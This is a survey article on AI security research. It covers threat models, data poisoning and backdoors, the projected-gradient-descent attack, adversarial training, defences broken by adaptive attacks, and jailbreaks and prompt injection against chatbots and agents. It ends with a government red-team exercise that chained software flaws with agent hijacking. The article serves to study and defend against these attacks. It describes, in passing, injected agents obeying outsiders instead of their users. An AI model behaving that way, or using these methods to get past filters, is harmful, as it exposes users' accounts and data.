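# Research on Protecting AI Systems from Attack: Red Teaming, Formal Verification, Privacy Techniques and Secure Hardware

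## The research agendas and the attacks they set out to prevent

Research on protecting AI systems from attack is a branch of computer security. It studies how people try to make an AI system give wrong answers, copy it, or extract private information from it, and how to stop them or make such attacks harder. Much of it carries over from older work on protecting computers and networks, but AI systems also have weak points that ordinary programs lack, because nobody writes out their behaviour line by line. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers published five agendas for further work. They named techniques including adversarial testing (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property), ways of computing on private data without exposing it, and computer chips with security features.

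### What a trained model is

Most current AI systems use machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The result is a model, a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a medical record, into an output, such as a label or a score. A model that sorts inputs into categories is called a classifier. The function's behavior depends on a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

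Training sets the model's weights. The training program runs examples through the model, compares the outputs with the right answers, and computes the loss, a single number that grows with the error. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly. It shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more examples. After enough rounds, the engineers freeze the weights, measure the model's accuracy on test data (examples kept out of training), and use it on new inputs. Running the finished model on an input is called inference. Chatbot models are trained in much the same way, with text as the input and a probability for every possible next fragment of text as the output.

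Nearly all of these methods rest on the assumption that the inputs people send in later will resemble the training examples. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, showed what follows when they don't. The illustration is a medical insurer's model that puts each applicant into one of three groups: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. A model like this computes a raw score z for each group and turns the scores into proportions with a formula called softmax:

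pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The proportions always add up to 1, so an applicant whose records mention only short sight, which is unrelated to any of the groups, is still assigned to one of them. This is a nuisance when applicants are honest, but an attacker deliberately looks for such inputs.

### Where an attacker can get at a model

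An attacker can get at a model through its training data, its inputs, its outputs, its weights, or the computer that hosts it. Few attackers can reach all five, so security researchers start from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A threat model for a bank's fraud detector might describe a thief with a stolen card who wants one payment to go through. The thief knows roughly what banks look for and can choose the shop, time and amount, but cannot see the weights. Researchers call an attacker who has the weights a white-box attacker, and one who can only send inputs and see the outputs a black-box attacker.

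Computer security specialists classify damage by which of three properties an attack violates. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, integrity means that data and results stay correct, and availability means that the system keeps working for its users.

In data poisoning, an attack on integrity, someone plants training data that makes the resulting model misbehave. Suppose a mail service retrains its spam filter every week on its users' reports. A spammer opens a thousand accounts and uses them to mark the spammer's own adverts as wanted mail, and after a few weeks the adverts get through. Stoica, Song and colleagues pointed out in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI* (2017) that systems that regularly retrain on data from unreliable sources are especially exposed. A subtler form of poisoning leaves a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains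 a trigger the attacker chose, such as a particular sticker in a photograph.

Attackers can also target a model's integrity at inference, using adversarial examples. These are inputs altered on purpose, often slightly, so that the model gets them wrong. The usual illustration is a stop sign with a few marks on it, which a human driver still reads as "stop" but a self-driving car's software classifies as a yield sign.

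Confidentiality covers both the model and its training data. The simplest breach is theft of the weights by a network intruder or an employee. Model extraction gets a similar result without access to the file, because the attacker rebuilds a copy of the model from its answers to queries. For instance, a rival of a firm that sells price estimates for used cars could buy a hundred thousand estimates and train its own model on them. Extraction can also help with other attacks. Papernot described how an attacker can train a substitute on a black-box model's answers, search the substitute for adversarial examples, and then send those to the original. They often work because different models make many of the same mistakes.

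Other attacks on confidentiality expose information about the people in the training data. Membership inference determines whether a given record was in that data. If a clinic trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can tell that a neighbour's record was used learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Model inversion recovers some of the data itself, such as a recognisable face from the model in an office door lock.

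Papernot warned that a side channel on the chips that run a model could expose the data passing through them. A side channel is a leak through physical or timing effects, such as power use, rather than through a program's outputs. On this view, a model can only be as secure as its host, and the first job is to establish the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

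Attacks on a system's integrity often harm its availability too. In Papernot's example, a network controller relies on a model to detect intruders, and an attacker who fools the model may bring down the controller and the whole network. Similarly, a poisoned spam filter that discards one in ten legitimate messages soon makes an office's email unusable.

Any of these attacks can be adaptive, meaning that the attacker designed it with knowledge of the defence. Papernot thought defenders should expect this, since models rarely stay secret. An insider can leak the model, or someone can take apart a device that carries a copy.

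### Who wrote the agendas, and what they wanted to protect

Three of the agendas came from scientists who wanted AI systems that would hold up. The oldest grew out of a conference in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter in support of its priorities. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, wrote it with Daniel Dewey of Oxford and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a text that *AI Magazine* had printed the year before, divided the technical work into four areas:

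- Verification: proving that a system satisfies its formal requirements ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets those requirements doesn't also do something unwanted ("Did I build the right system?"). Tell a robot vacuum cleaner to pick up as much dirt as possible, and it may empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again.
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation by people with no right to interfere.
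- Control: keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running.

Attackers appear mainly in the discussion of security, which is only a few paragraphs long. But Russell and colleagues tied security closely to verification. Intruders usually get in through bugs, so formally verified software would shut out many of them, including those who exploited flaws like Heartbleed, the 2014 bug that let outsiders read the memory of web servers. The researchers did not expect proofs to remove every flaw.

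Fourteen Berkeley researchers who build large computer systems wrote the 2017 paper. Three of its nine research topics concern security: isolated areas of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read, resistance to poisoned data and adversarial examples, and learning from confidential data that belongs to several owners. The third topic came from commercial needs. A large bank had told Stoica and colleagues that it and its competitors wanted to pool their records to catch fraud. A health provider wanted rival hospitals to train a shared model of flu outbreaks without letting anyone use the records for another purpose. Companies were also moving their AI work onto rented servers that they did not control and might share with competitors. The researchers wanted protections that would let organisations work together on such servers without having to trust one another.

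The 2018 paper is based on a talk that Nicolas Papernot, then a researcher at Google Brain, gave at AISec, a workshop on AI and security. He examined how far machine learning could meet each of ten principles for secure computer systems that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder had set down in the 1970s, and drew three research directions from this. The first was to check a model against a security policy before use and to check each answer before releasing it. The second was to keep tamper-proof logs from which an attack could be reconstructed. The third was to define security and privacy for machine learning as exactly as cryptographers define what it means to break a code. Papernot's agenda was the most ambitious of the five. In 2018 privacy was much closer to the third goal than security was, because it already had a precise definition, while security was described only informally, as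 the model doing its task and nothing else.

The other two agendas started from the people an attack would hurt. In February 2017 Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk held a workshop in Oxford on "bad actor risks" in AI. Some participants stayed for a second day and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. A year later Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) published the results in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had 26 authors from universities, think tanks, a digital rights group, a security company and the AI developer OpenAI. The report covers AI as a weapon, as when a program writes thousands of personalised scam emails, as well as attacks on AI systems. For the latter, Brundage and his colleagues worried about scale, because one adversarial example can make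 many robots fail at once if they all run the same model.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* named four priority areas for research. The first was learning from the cybersecurity community, which included red teaming (structured attacks by people acting as the enemy), formal verification and secure hardware. The second was openness, meaning how much AI research to publish and whether to offer powerful models only through a central service. The third was a culture of responsibility among researchers, and the fourth was a mix of technical and policy measures, including privacy protection.

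*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) addressed a different problem, which was that outsiders could not check what AI developers said about their own systems. The report followed a workshop in April 2019 and had 59 authors, ten of whom had worked on the 2018 report. One of its examples is a person who wants to run sensitive documents through a new translation system but cannot test the company's promise of privacy. The report compared this with air travel, where passengers trust the technology, laws and institutions behind an aeroplane rather than the manufacturer's publicity. Its ten recommendations included red team exercises, payments to people who report flaws, tools for privacy-preserving machine learning and security features in AI chips. Here the same techniques have a new purpose, which is to give users, regulators and competitors evidence they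 can examine. The report acknowledged that this would not be enough by itself, since some important claims cannot be checked at all.

The agendas are not fully independent. They share authors, and the 2018 report cites the Berkeley paper for the idea of using secure processor areas for AI. Their agreement on a list of techniques shows what a fairly small group of people found promising, but it is weak evidence that the techniques would work.

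### Making an attack achieve less, and making it cost more

A defence can limit what a successful attack accomplishes or make attacks more expensive to attempt. The appendix to the 2018 report includes both aims, under separate headings. Among the properties worth proving about an AI system, Brundage and colleagues listed that its ability to be deceived by adversarial inputs is "bounded to some extent", which would limit an attack's effect. In their discussion of central services, they suggested that a provider could slow down or charge for use, so that large-scale automated scams "could be made less economical".

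Raising the cost of each attempt and capping the loss from a success can both stop an attacker who wants money. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, G the attacker's gain from a success, and c the cost of an attempt. The attacker will continue as long as p × G is greater than c. If a scam email works once in a thousand times and brings in $200, each message is worth 20 cents to the sender. The scam is profitable if a message costs one cent to send, but not if it costs 50 cents. It also stops being profitable at one cent if the bank caps the loss at $5 per victim, since each message is then worth half a cent. A hostile government that wants one particular account, and doesn't care what it spends, will pay the 50 cents, so only the cap affects it.

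Papernot borrowed the computer scientist Butler Lampson's point that no real system is perfectly secure. It is easy enough, for example, to break into a house or forge a credit card. Protection makes a successful attack harder, and sensible people buy it until its cost balances the cost of recovering from the attacks that still succeed.

Saltzer and Schroeder called the corresponding principle the work factor: a designer should compare the effort needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Papernot's example is the CAPTCHA, the distorted-text puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. Designing one that no AI can solve makes little sense when an attacker can cheaply hire people to solve them. Early research on fooling machine-learning systems did consider the resources an attack required. Later work mostly did not, which Papernot thought was probably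 because so much of it dealt with images, which anyone can alter almost instantly and at will. Getting past a network monitor is harder, because the defenders keep changing which features of the traffic they examine.

The order in which attacker and defender act also matters, because an attacker who can study a finished defence has less work to do than one who has to commit first. Papernot compared backdoors with watermarks, which are backdoors that a model's owner plants to recognise stolen copies. The defender has the advantage against a backdoor, because the attacker has already planted it and the defender can then alter the model to remove it. A thief has the same advantage against a watermark, because the owner has to plant it first.

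Several of the defences in Papernot's talk make attacks harder without preventing them. A system can refuse to answer when the model's confidence is low, so an attacker must find inputs that produce a wrong answer with high confidence. An attacker can often raise the confidence by altering an input to inflate the model's raw scores. Doubling the insurer's scores from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0, for example, raises the top proportion from 0.67 to 0.87 without changing the order of the groups. Against poisoning, a model that keeps learning can test each update on separate data and discard any that changes its performance too much, which forces the attacker to work in small steps.

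Measures that make attacks harder often burden honest users as well. The 2018 proposal for central services drew on an old idea for fighting spam, in which the sender's computer must do a small calculation before each message. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the idea had critics. A calculation long enough to deter a spammer may also slow down a charity with a large mailing list. Brundage and colleagues also doubted that limits on the spread of AI code could fully prevent misuse, partly because determined and well-funded attackers can get the code by espionage. Against less capable attackers, they hoped for a combination of more secure systems, responsible disclosure of developments that people could misuse, and policymakers who know about the threats.

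### Three kinds of assurance

Anyone who claims that an AI system is secure should give others a reason to believe it. The techniques in the five agendas provide three kinds of reason: failed attacks, a proof from stated assumptions, and the cost of an attack.

Failed attacks are the easiest evidence to collect. A skilled team attacks the system, does not get in, and reports what it tried. The value of this evidence depends on the team's skill, time and access, and above all on whether its attacks were adaptive. Ordinary testing provides a different kind of evidence, because an attacker doesn't draw inputs at random. If a model is right on 99.9 per cent of test inputs, an attacker will search for the kinds of inputs it gets wrong. Papernot therefore asked for a shift from testing to verification. Even when a measurement shows that a model memorised very little of its training data, the model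 may still have memorised one person's record.

A proof can rule out unwanted behaviour, but only under stated assumptions. As Russell and colleagues put it, if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Here ψ is the specification. A system with a correct proof can still fail its owner if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong thing to ask for, as with the vacuum cleaner. Nobody can prove that a specification captures what people want, because what people want has no formal statement. When weighing a security claim, it makes sense to read the assumptions first.

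Researchers making an argument from cost accept that an attack is possible and estimate what it would take, such as the number of queries, the computing time, or a laboratory that can open up a chip. This argument needs a threat model more than the other two do, because a sum that stops a student won't stop an intelligence service. The estimate also goes out of date, because computing gets cheaper and later attackers can use published methods for free.

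In their 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues used "verification" loosely enough to cover all of this. They defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true people can assess using evidence and arguments. Formal proof was only one way of supporting such a claim, and they expected that most claims about AI development would never be established with certainty.

In practice, a single system needs more than one kind of protection. Suppose a company has proved that no small change to a photograph can alter its classifier's answer. The proof applies only to a particular set of weights, so an intruder who replaces the weights file on the server can still make the classifier give customers wrong answers. Preventing this depends on the server's security, and confidence in that security probably rests on how much a break-in would cost and how many people have attempted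 one.

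## Adversarial examples, poisoned data and the testing of defences

A claim that no small change to a photograph can alter a classifier's answer means little until someone says how small. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set two conditions. Take an image x and an altered copy x′. The copy is an adversarial example if it lies close to x and the classifier gives it a label other than the true label of x. If r is the perturbation radius, the farthest an attacker may move an input, the conditions are:

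‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r  and  c(x′) ≠ c*(x)

Here c(x′) is the classifier's answer for the altered copy and c*(x) is the true label of the original.

The upright bars stand for distance, which researchers measure in more than one way. A colour photograph on a computer is a list of numbers from 0 to 255, three for each pixel. Most of the image results below use ℓ∞, the largest change to any one of those numbers. With r = 8, an attacker may change every number by up to 8, about 3 per cent of the range, and people rarely see the difference. Another measure, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to all of them.

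This definition does not cover everything that fools a classifier. At r = 8 it excludes the stop sign with a few marks on it, because the marks change some pixels by far more than 8. The definition also makes sense only if the altered picture still deserves its old label, which is not the case when r is large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a plain grey square.

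### Projected gradient descent

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frogs, ships and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. At r = 8 each number can take up to 17 values, so the number of permitted copies of one image has about 3,780 digits. An attacker cannot try them all and needs a way to search.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard one. An attacker who has the weights can freeze them and compute the gradient for the image instead, which gives, for every number in the picture, whether raising it would make the model's error larger or smaller. The attack then runs as follows:

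1. Start from a random point within r of the original image.
2. Run the image through the model and compute the loss and its gradient with respect to each number.
3. Raise each number by a fixed step α if its gradient is positive, and lower it by α if the gradient is negative.
4. If any number is now more than r from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

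With Π for the projection, θ for the weights and y for the true label, one round is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))

Suppose a number starts at 100, with r = 8 and α = 2, so it may range from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 103. If the gradient stays positive, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The method is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss, which is the same as increasing the loss.

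A simplified model shows how such small changes can have a large effect. It scores "ship" by multiplying each of the image's 3,072 numbers by either 0.001 or −0.001 and adding up the results. Moving each number up or down by 8 at random typically shifts the score by only about 0.4, because the changes mostly cancel. If an attacker instead moves every number by 8 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 24.6. Neural networks are more complicated, but one explanation for adversarial examples is that the networks behave largely like such sums.

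The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step version of PGD that needs less computation and moves every number the full distance r at once. PGD usually finds worse errors because it recomputes the gradient along the way. To test PGD's reliability, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that their search could have missed isolated points with higher loss.

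### Adversarial training

Adversarial training uses the attack as a source of training examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner part by finding the change δ that most increases the model's loss on a given image, and the defender solves the outer part by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images with their original labels. A theorem by the mathematician John Danskin implies that, under certain conditions, a step that lowers the loss at the attacker's best δ also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the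 experiments.

If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a very low loss would guarantee that no permitted attack works. PGD finds a high point that may not be the highest, so a low loss under PGD does not give this guarantee. Ruling out every permitted attack takes a proof, or a statistical certificate for a randomised version of the classifier.

How well adversarial training works depends heavily on the strength of the attack used in training, and also on the size of the network. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM at larger radii resisted the narrow range of alterations it makes but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image the same label.

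Mądry and colleagues trained their larger CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of PGD, with r = 8 and α = 2. It classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2 per cent after ordinary training. Against a 20-step attack, its accuracy was 45.8 per cent. They called this robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

The comparison with today's best models uses RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) described the model that led the leaderboard in April 2026. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reported a slightly higher score, which the leaderboard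 did not include. The figures below are all for CIFAR-10 with r = 8.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The best models still misclassify about a quarter of these tiny images under attack. Most of the gain came from more data and more computing. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million images made by image generators. They also fitted curves to many training runs, and the curves for accuracy under attack level off near 90 per cent however large the model and dataset become. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations by their estimate, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the AI chips then in use.

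They then showed people the altered images that had beaten their best model. In this small study, people's accuracy was also around 90 per cent, because the attack had changed roughly one image in ten so much that the old label no longer fitted. An altered horse, for example, might no longer look like a horse. The benchmark counts these cases as errors, which explains some of the remaining gap, but the gap between 75 and 90 per cent is still due to the models.

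Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with undefended ones and finds a substantial loss of accuracy even when the designs are the same. The robust CIFAR-10 models it compares score between 82 and 94 per cent on unaltered images, while the best undefended models score close to 100. A company that uses a robust model accepts this lower accuracy on all its ordinary inputs, even if most of its customers are honest.

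### Hidden gradients and the defences of the late 2010s

In 2017 Stoica and colleagues wrote that there were "no effective solutions" to adversarial examples at inference. They asked researchers to explain why such examples are so easy to find, to identify which defences or combinations of defences might work, and to develop systematic ways of evaluating a defence, the last of which turned out to be the most urgent.

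Researchers already had a shared set of tools in CleverHans, a free software library of standard attacks documented in a technical report by Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016). It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. *A Counter-Forensic Method for CNN-Based Camera Model Identification* (2018), a paper on disguising which camera took a photograph, repeats the case for such a library. If every team writes its own attack, a model may score well only because the attack was badly written. Papernot recalled that CleverHans needed a very simple way of reading a model's predictions, because users otherwise often introduced numerical errors that spoiled the attack.

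Ian Goodfellow, one of the developers of the CleverHans library, told researchers in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that benchmarking with it would make them sure of their model's robustness to the best known attacks. That assurance is limited because an attacker can invent a new attack.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised at the 2017 NIPS conference. Teams could enter an attack that caused any wrong answer, an attack that caused a particular wrong answer, or a defence. The organisers held back 5,000 photographs, let each attack change the pixel values by up to a limit set between 4 and 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and tested every defence on the altered images. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the method that won both attack categories. It repeats gradient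 steps like PGD's but keeps some of the direction of earlier steps, and it attacks several models at once in the hope that images which fool all of them will also fool an unseen one.

The winning defence among 107 teams, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), cleaned each image before four classifiers labelled it together. The cleaner was trained on 14 kinds of attack. The organisers scored defences on their average accuracy over all submitted attacks, which made the winner look stronger than it was. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), which supplied one of the contest's baseline defences, reports that the winner's accuracy fell to 11.8 per cent on some attacks, and a real attacker would use those. The contest was also an easier test than most defenders can expect in practice, because attackers had to submit their programs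 without being able to probe the finished defences.

In the same period, many published defences seemed to do very well against PGD. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that their designers claimed were secure even against an attacker with the model's weights. They left out two that came with proofs. Seven of the nine relied on what they named obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless for finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves, so PGD failed to find them and the designers concluded that their models were robust. With new attacks, Athalye and colleagues completely broke six of the seven and partly broke the other.

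Thermometer encoding shows how this happens. It replaces each pixel value with a row of on-off flags, so that 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes six ones and four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually flips no flag, which leaves an attacker no gradient to follow. Combined with adversarial training, the defence had scored 80 per cent at r = 8 against an attack its designers wrote for it. Athalye and colleagues ran the flags as normal when computing the model's answer, but treated each flag as a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Accuracy dropped to 30 per cent. Adversarial training without the encoding reached about 50 per cent, so adding the encoding had weakened the model, because it had been trained against a weak attack.

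Randomness also hides gradients. One defence resized each image by a random amount and padded it before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8 per cent, and they dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices and reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend cleaned each image through a long chain of computations, which shrank the gradient almost to nothing. Its designers claimed 46 per cent accuracy under attack, but an attack using an approximate gradient cut that to 9 per cent.

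The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. One of them, the Mądry model, kept 47 per cent accuracy in these tests.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence may be masking its gradients. For example, one-step attacks do better than iterative ones, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Another sign is that an attacker without the model's weights does better than one who has them, since the second attacker could always ignore the weights. The first attacker may be using a substitute model whose gradients are still usable.

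### What a surviving defence has shown

Athalye and colleagues count an attack as adaptive only if it is constructed after the defence is complete and has no limits except those of the threat model. If the designers change the defence in response, testing starts again with the new version.

A model's true accuracy under attack is its accuracy against the worst permitted change to each image. Any particular attack finds only some of those changes, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit, which a better attack can only lower. The same Mądry model was 56.1 per cent accurate against FGSM, 50.0 per cent against seven steps of PGD and 45.8 per cent against 20 steps. Surviving a weak attack is therefore very little evidence that a defence will withstand a different one.

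Athalye and colleagues recommend testing a defence with several attacks and scoring each image by the most successful one. If attack A fools a model on only the first of two images and attack B on only the second, the model's accuracy averaged over the two attacks is 50 per cent. But an attacker who can run both will fool it on both images, which makes its accuracy zero.

Even a respected standard attack such as AutoAttack can overstate the strength of a defence built after it. One team added an extra operation to the internal calculations of the top model on the RobustBench leaderboard, and its AutoAttack score rose from 73.71 to 75.28 per cent. An attack that took account of the new operation cut the score to 73.10 per cent, slightly below the original model's. Another entry fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent when testers also used adversarial examples computed on the older model it was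 built on.

Opinions differ on how much effort a tester should allow the attacker. Athalye and colleagues reject artificial limits on computing, arguing that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. But the argument that a defence makes attacks such as scams unprofitable depends on such differences. Both positions make sense, since a defender who claims that attacks fail must test against the strongest attack available, while one who claims that attacks are expensive can report their cost instead.

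### Defences for language models

Chatbots brought new versions of the problem. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its makers have told it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material the model will read, such as an email, so that it obeys the outsider instead of the person it is working for. *Position* (2025) argues that the field has made no progress on language models, and that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones. With images, a tester can check whether every pixel stayed within r of its original value and whether the label is wrong. There is no equally clear rule for which sentences an attacker may write or what counts as a harmful answer.

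*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reported that adaptive attacks had already broken over 50 published defences, and predicted that defences for language models would not get the same scrutiny. Large models are expensive to run and automatic attacks on them are inefficient, so many researchers would lack the money or incentive to test other people's defences.

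Eight months later, a group that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ran such a test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences, using against each the method they thought most likely to beat it. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the group's attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

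In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed text, scored how close the model came to misbehaving, and used the scores to propose better text. Some versions used gradients, others trained a second language model to write the proposals, and others kept and varied the best attempts. The group also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

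The defences fell into four groups:

- Extra instructions to the model, such as marking which text to trust or repeating the user's request after the untrusted material. For two of these, the stock attacks in a standard test had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time.
- Further training on known attacks. One such defence had reported a 2 per cent success rate for attackers, which rose to 96 per cent. Another failed every time.
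- Separate filters that try to spot malicious text. Three of the four let through more than 90 per cent of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71 per cent.
- Hidden checks that rely on the attacker not knowing a secret. One of these failed 76 per cent of the time against attackers who knew nothing of the check, and 95 per cent against those who knew how it worked.

These rates show that the original tests were far too easy. They can't be used to rank the defences, because the group tested each one on the tasks its designers had used. They also don't show how much computing power an attack needs, since the attackers were deliberately given plenty. As with FGSM in 2017, the training results show that a model trained on a fixed set of attacks learns to resist those attacks but not necessarily others.

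People were better attackers than programs. On a selection of cases that both tried, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded on all of them. The reverse had been true for images, where a short program running PGD beats anyone who edits pixels by hand. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend that laboratories keep using human attackers and give them the details of the defence, much as in red-team exercises on whole systems. They also checked the successes by hand, because they had found that the automatic judges which decide whether an answer is harmful can be fooled.

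The weaker defences still have some value. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. One large study doesn't refute the prediction that few outsiders would do such tests, especially since its team included staff from three leading AI companies.

### Poisoned data

Data poisoning happens earlier, while the model is still learning. In 2017 Stoica and colleagues at Berkeley gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations and soon began posting offensive messages on Twitter. They saw two main open problems, which were how to detect poisoned data and how to build systems that learn well even when some of it gets through.

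To repair the damage, they also proposed recording where each piece of training data came from, so that a system's owners can trace a change in behaviour to the source that caused it. If a source proves fraudulent, the owners can replay the training without it, ideally recomputing only the parts it affected. The same records would help when someone withdraws their data for legal reasons. The repair depends on somebody noticing the fraud, which is difficult when a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears.

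Papernot suggested training several models on separate supplies of data and combining their answers. Suppose ten models, each trained on a different source, vote seven to three that an email is spam. An attacker who controls one source can switch one vote, which makes it six to four and leaves the majority unchanged. An attacker who controls two can force a tie. However, each model learns from only a tenth of the data, and the protection disappears if all ten sources copied from the same website.

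Defences against poisoning have had the same testing problems as defences against adversarial examples. Nasr and colleagues list poisoning and backdoors among the areas where researchers have repeatedly broken published defences. An adaptive test of a data filter has to let the poisoner see how the filter works before choosing what data to plant.

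## Red teaming

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on its own. A real attacker can target any part of a company, including its servers, suppliers and staff, and red teaming can test all of these together. Brundage and colleagues defined it in 2020 as an organised search for weaknesses in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, usually by people who adopt an attacker's outlook and methods. The 2018 report uses a narrower definition from the military and computer security, in which a "red team" of security experts or staff attacks the organisation's own systems and practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage. A "blue team" may try to stop them.

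### How it differs from other checks

Suppose a bank's website has a chatbot that can move money between accounts. A red team would get a goal, such as moving £1,000 out of a stranger's account, and could pursue it by any route the rules allow, including a phone call to the help desk. The bank could also order other checks:

- Penetration testing: testers look for weaknesses in a fixed list of machines and report every way in that they can demonstrate. They leave the help desk alone, because it isn't on the list.
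- Benchmark evaluation: a program sends the chatbot a fixed set of, say, 500 fraudulent requests and counts the refusals. Next year's chatbot can take the same test, so the bank can compare the scores. Red teamers make up attacks as they go, so their results are harder to compare but more likely to include something the bank had not thought of.
- Auditing: an auditor compares what the bank does, or did, with a rule or a promise. One question might be whether the bank ran a red team exercise before the launch, and how good it was.
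- Bug bounties: the bank offers money to any outsider who reports a flaw. Nobody assigns the work, so one feature may attract fifty people and another none.

AI developers use the term "red teaming" more loosely. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) applies it both to jailbreaking a model and to testing whether a model can help with dangerous work. The paper divides the study of misuse into three questions: whether a system can do a harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and whether anyone actually uses it that way. Red teaming mainly answers the first. For example, a team that gets a chatbot to write one convincing scam email has shown that the chatbot can do so, but not how often it would or whether a scammer would find it worth the trouble.

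### One exercise, from scope to retest

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI systems, looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for a user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the exercise, along with work by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), another government tester.

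A red-teaming exercise starts with its scope, the list of what the team may attack. Written permission matters because breaking into a computer without it is a crime. When CAISI tested OpenAI's agent, early access helped its testers learn the system's design, and they later attacked the released version.

In CAISI's threat model, a sophisticated attacker wants control of a user's session. An agent often works inside accounts that the user has logged into, so whoever controls the agent can act as the user.

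The testers found two new conventional software flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, which is prompt injection against an agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker remotely control the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

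A good report explains how to reproduce the attack, what it requires, how often it works and what it lets an attacker do. It also has to explain how an attacker can combine the flaws. If CAISI had separately listed the two flaws it found, the developer would probably have given each a low priority.

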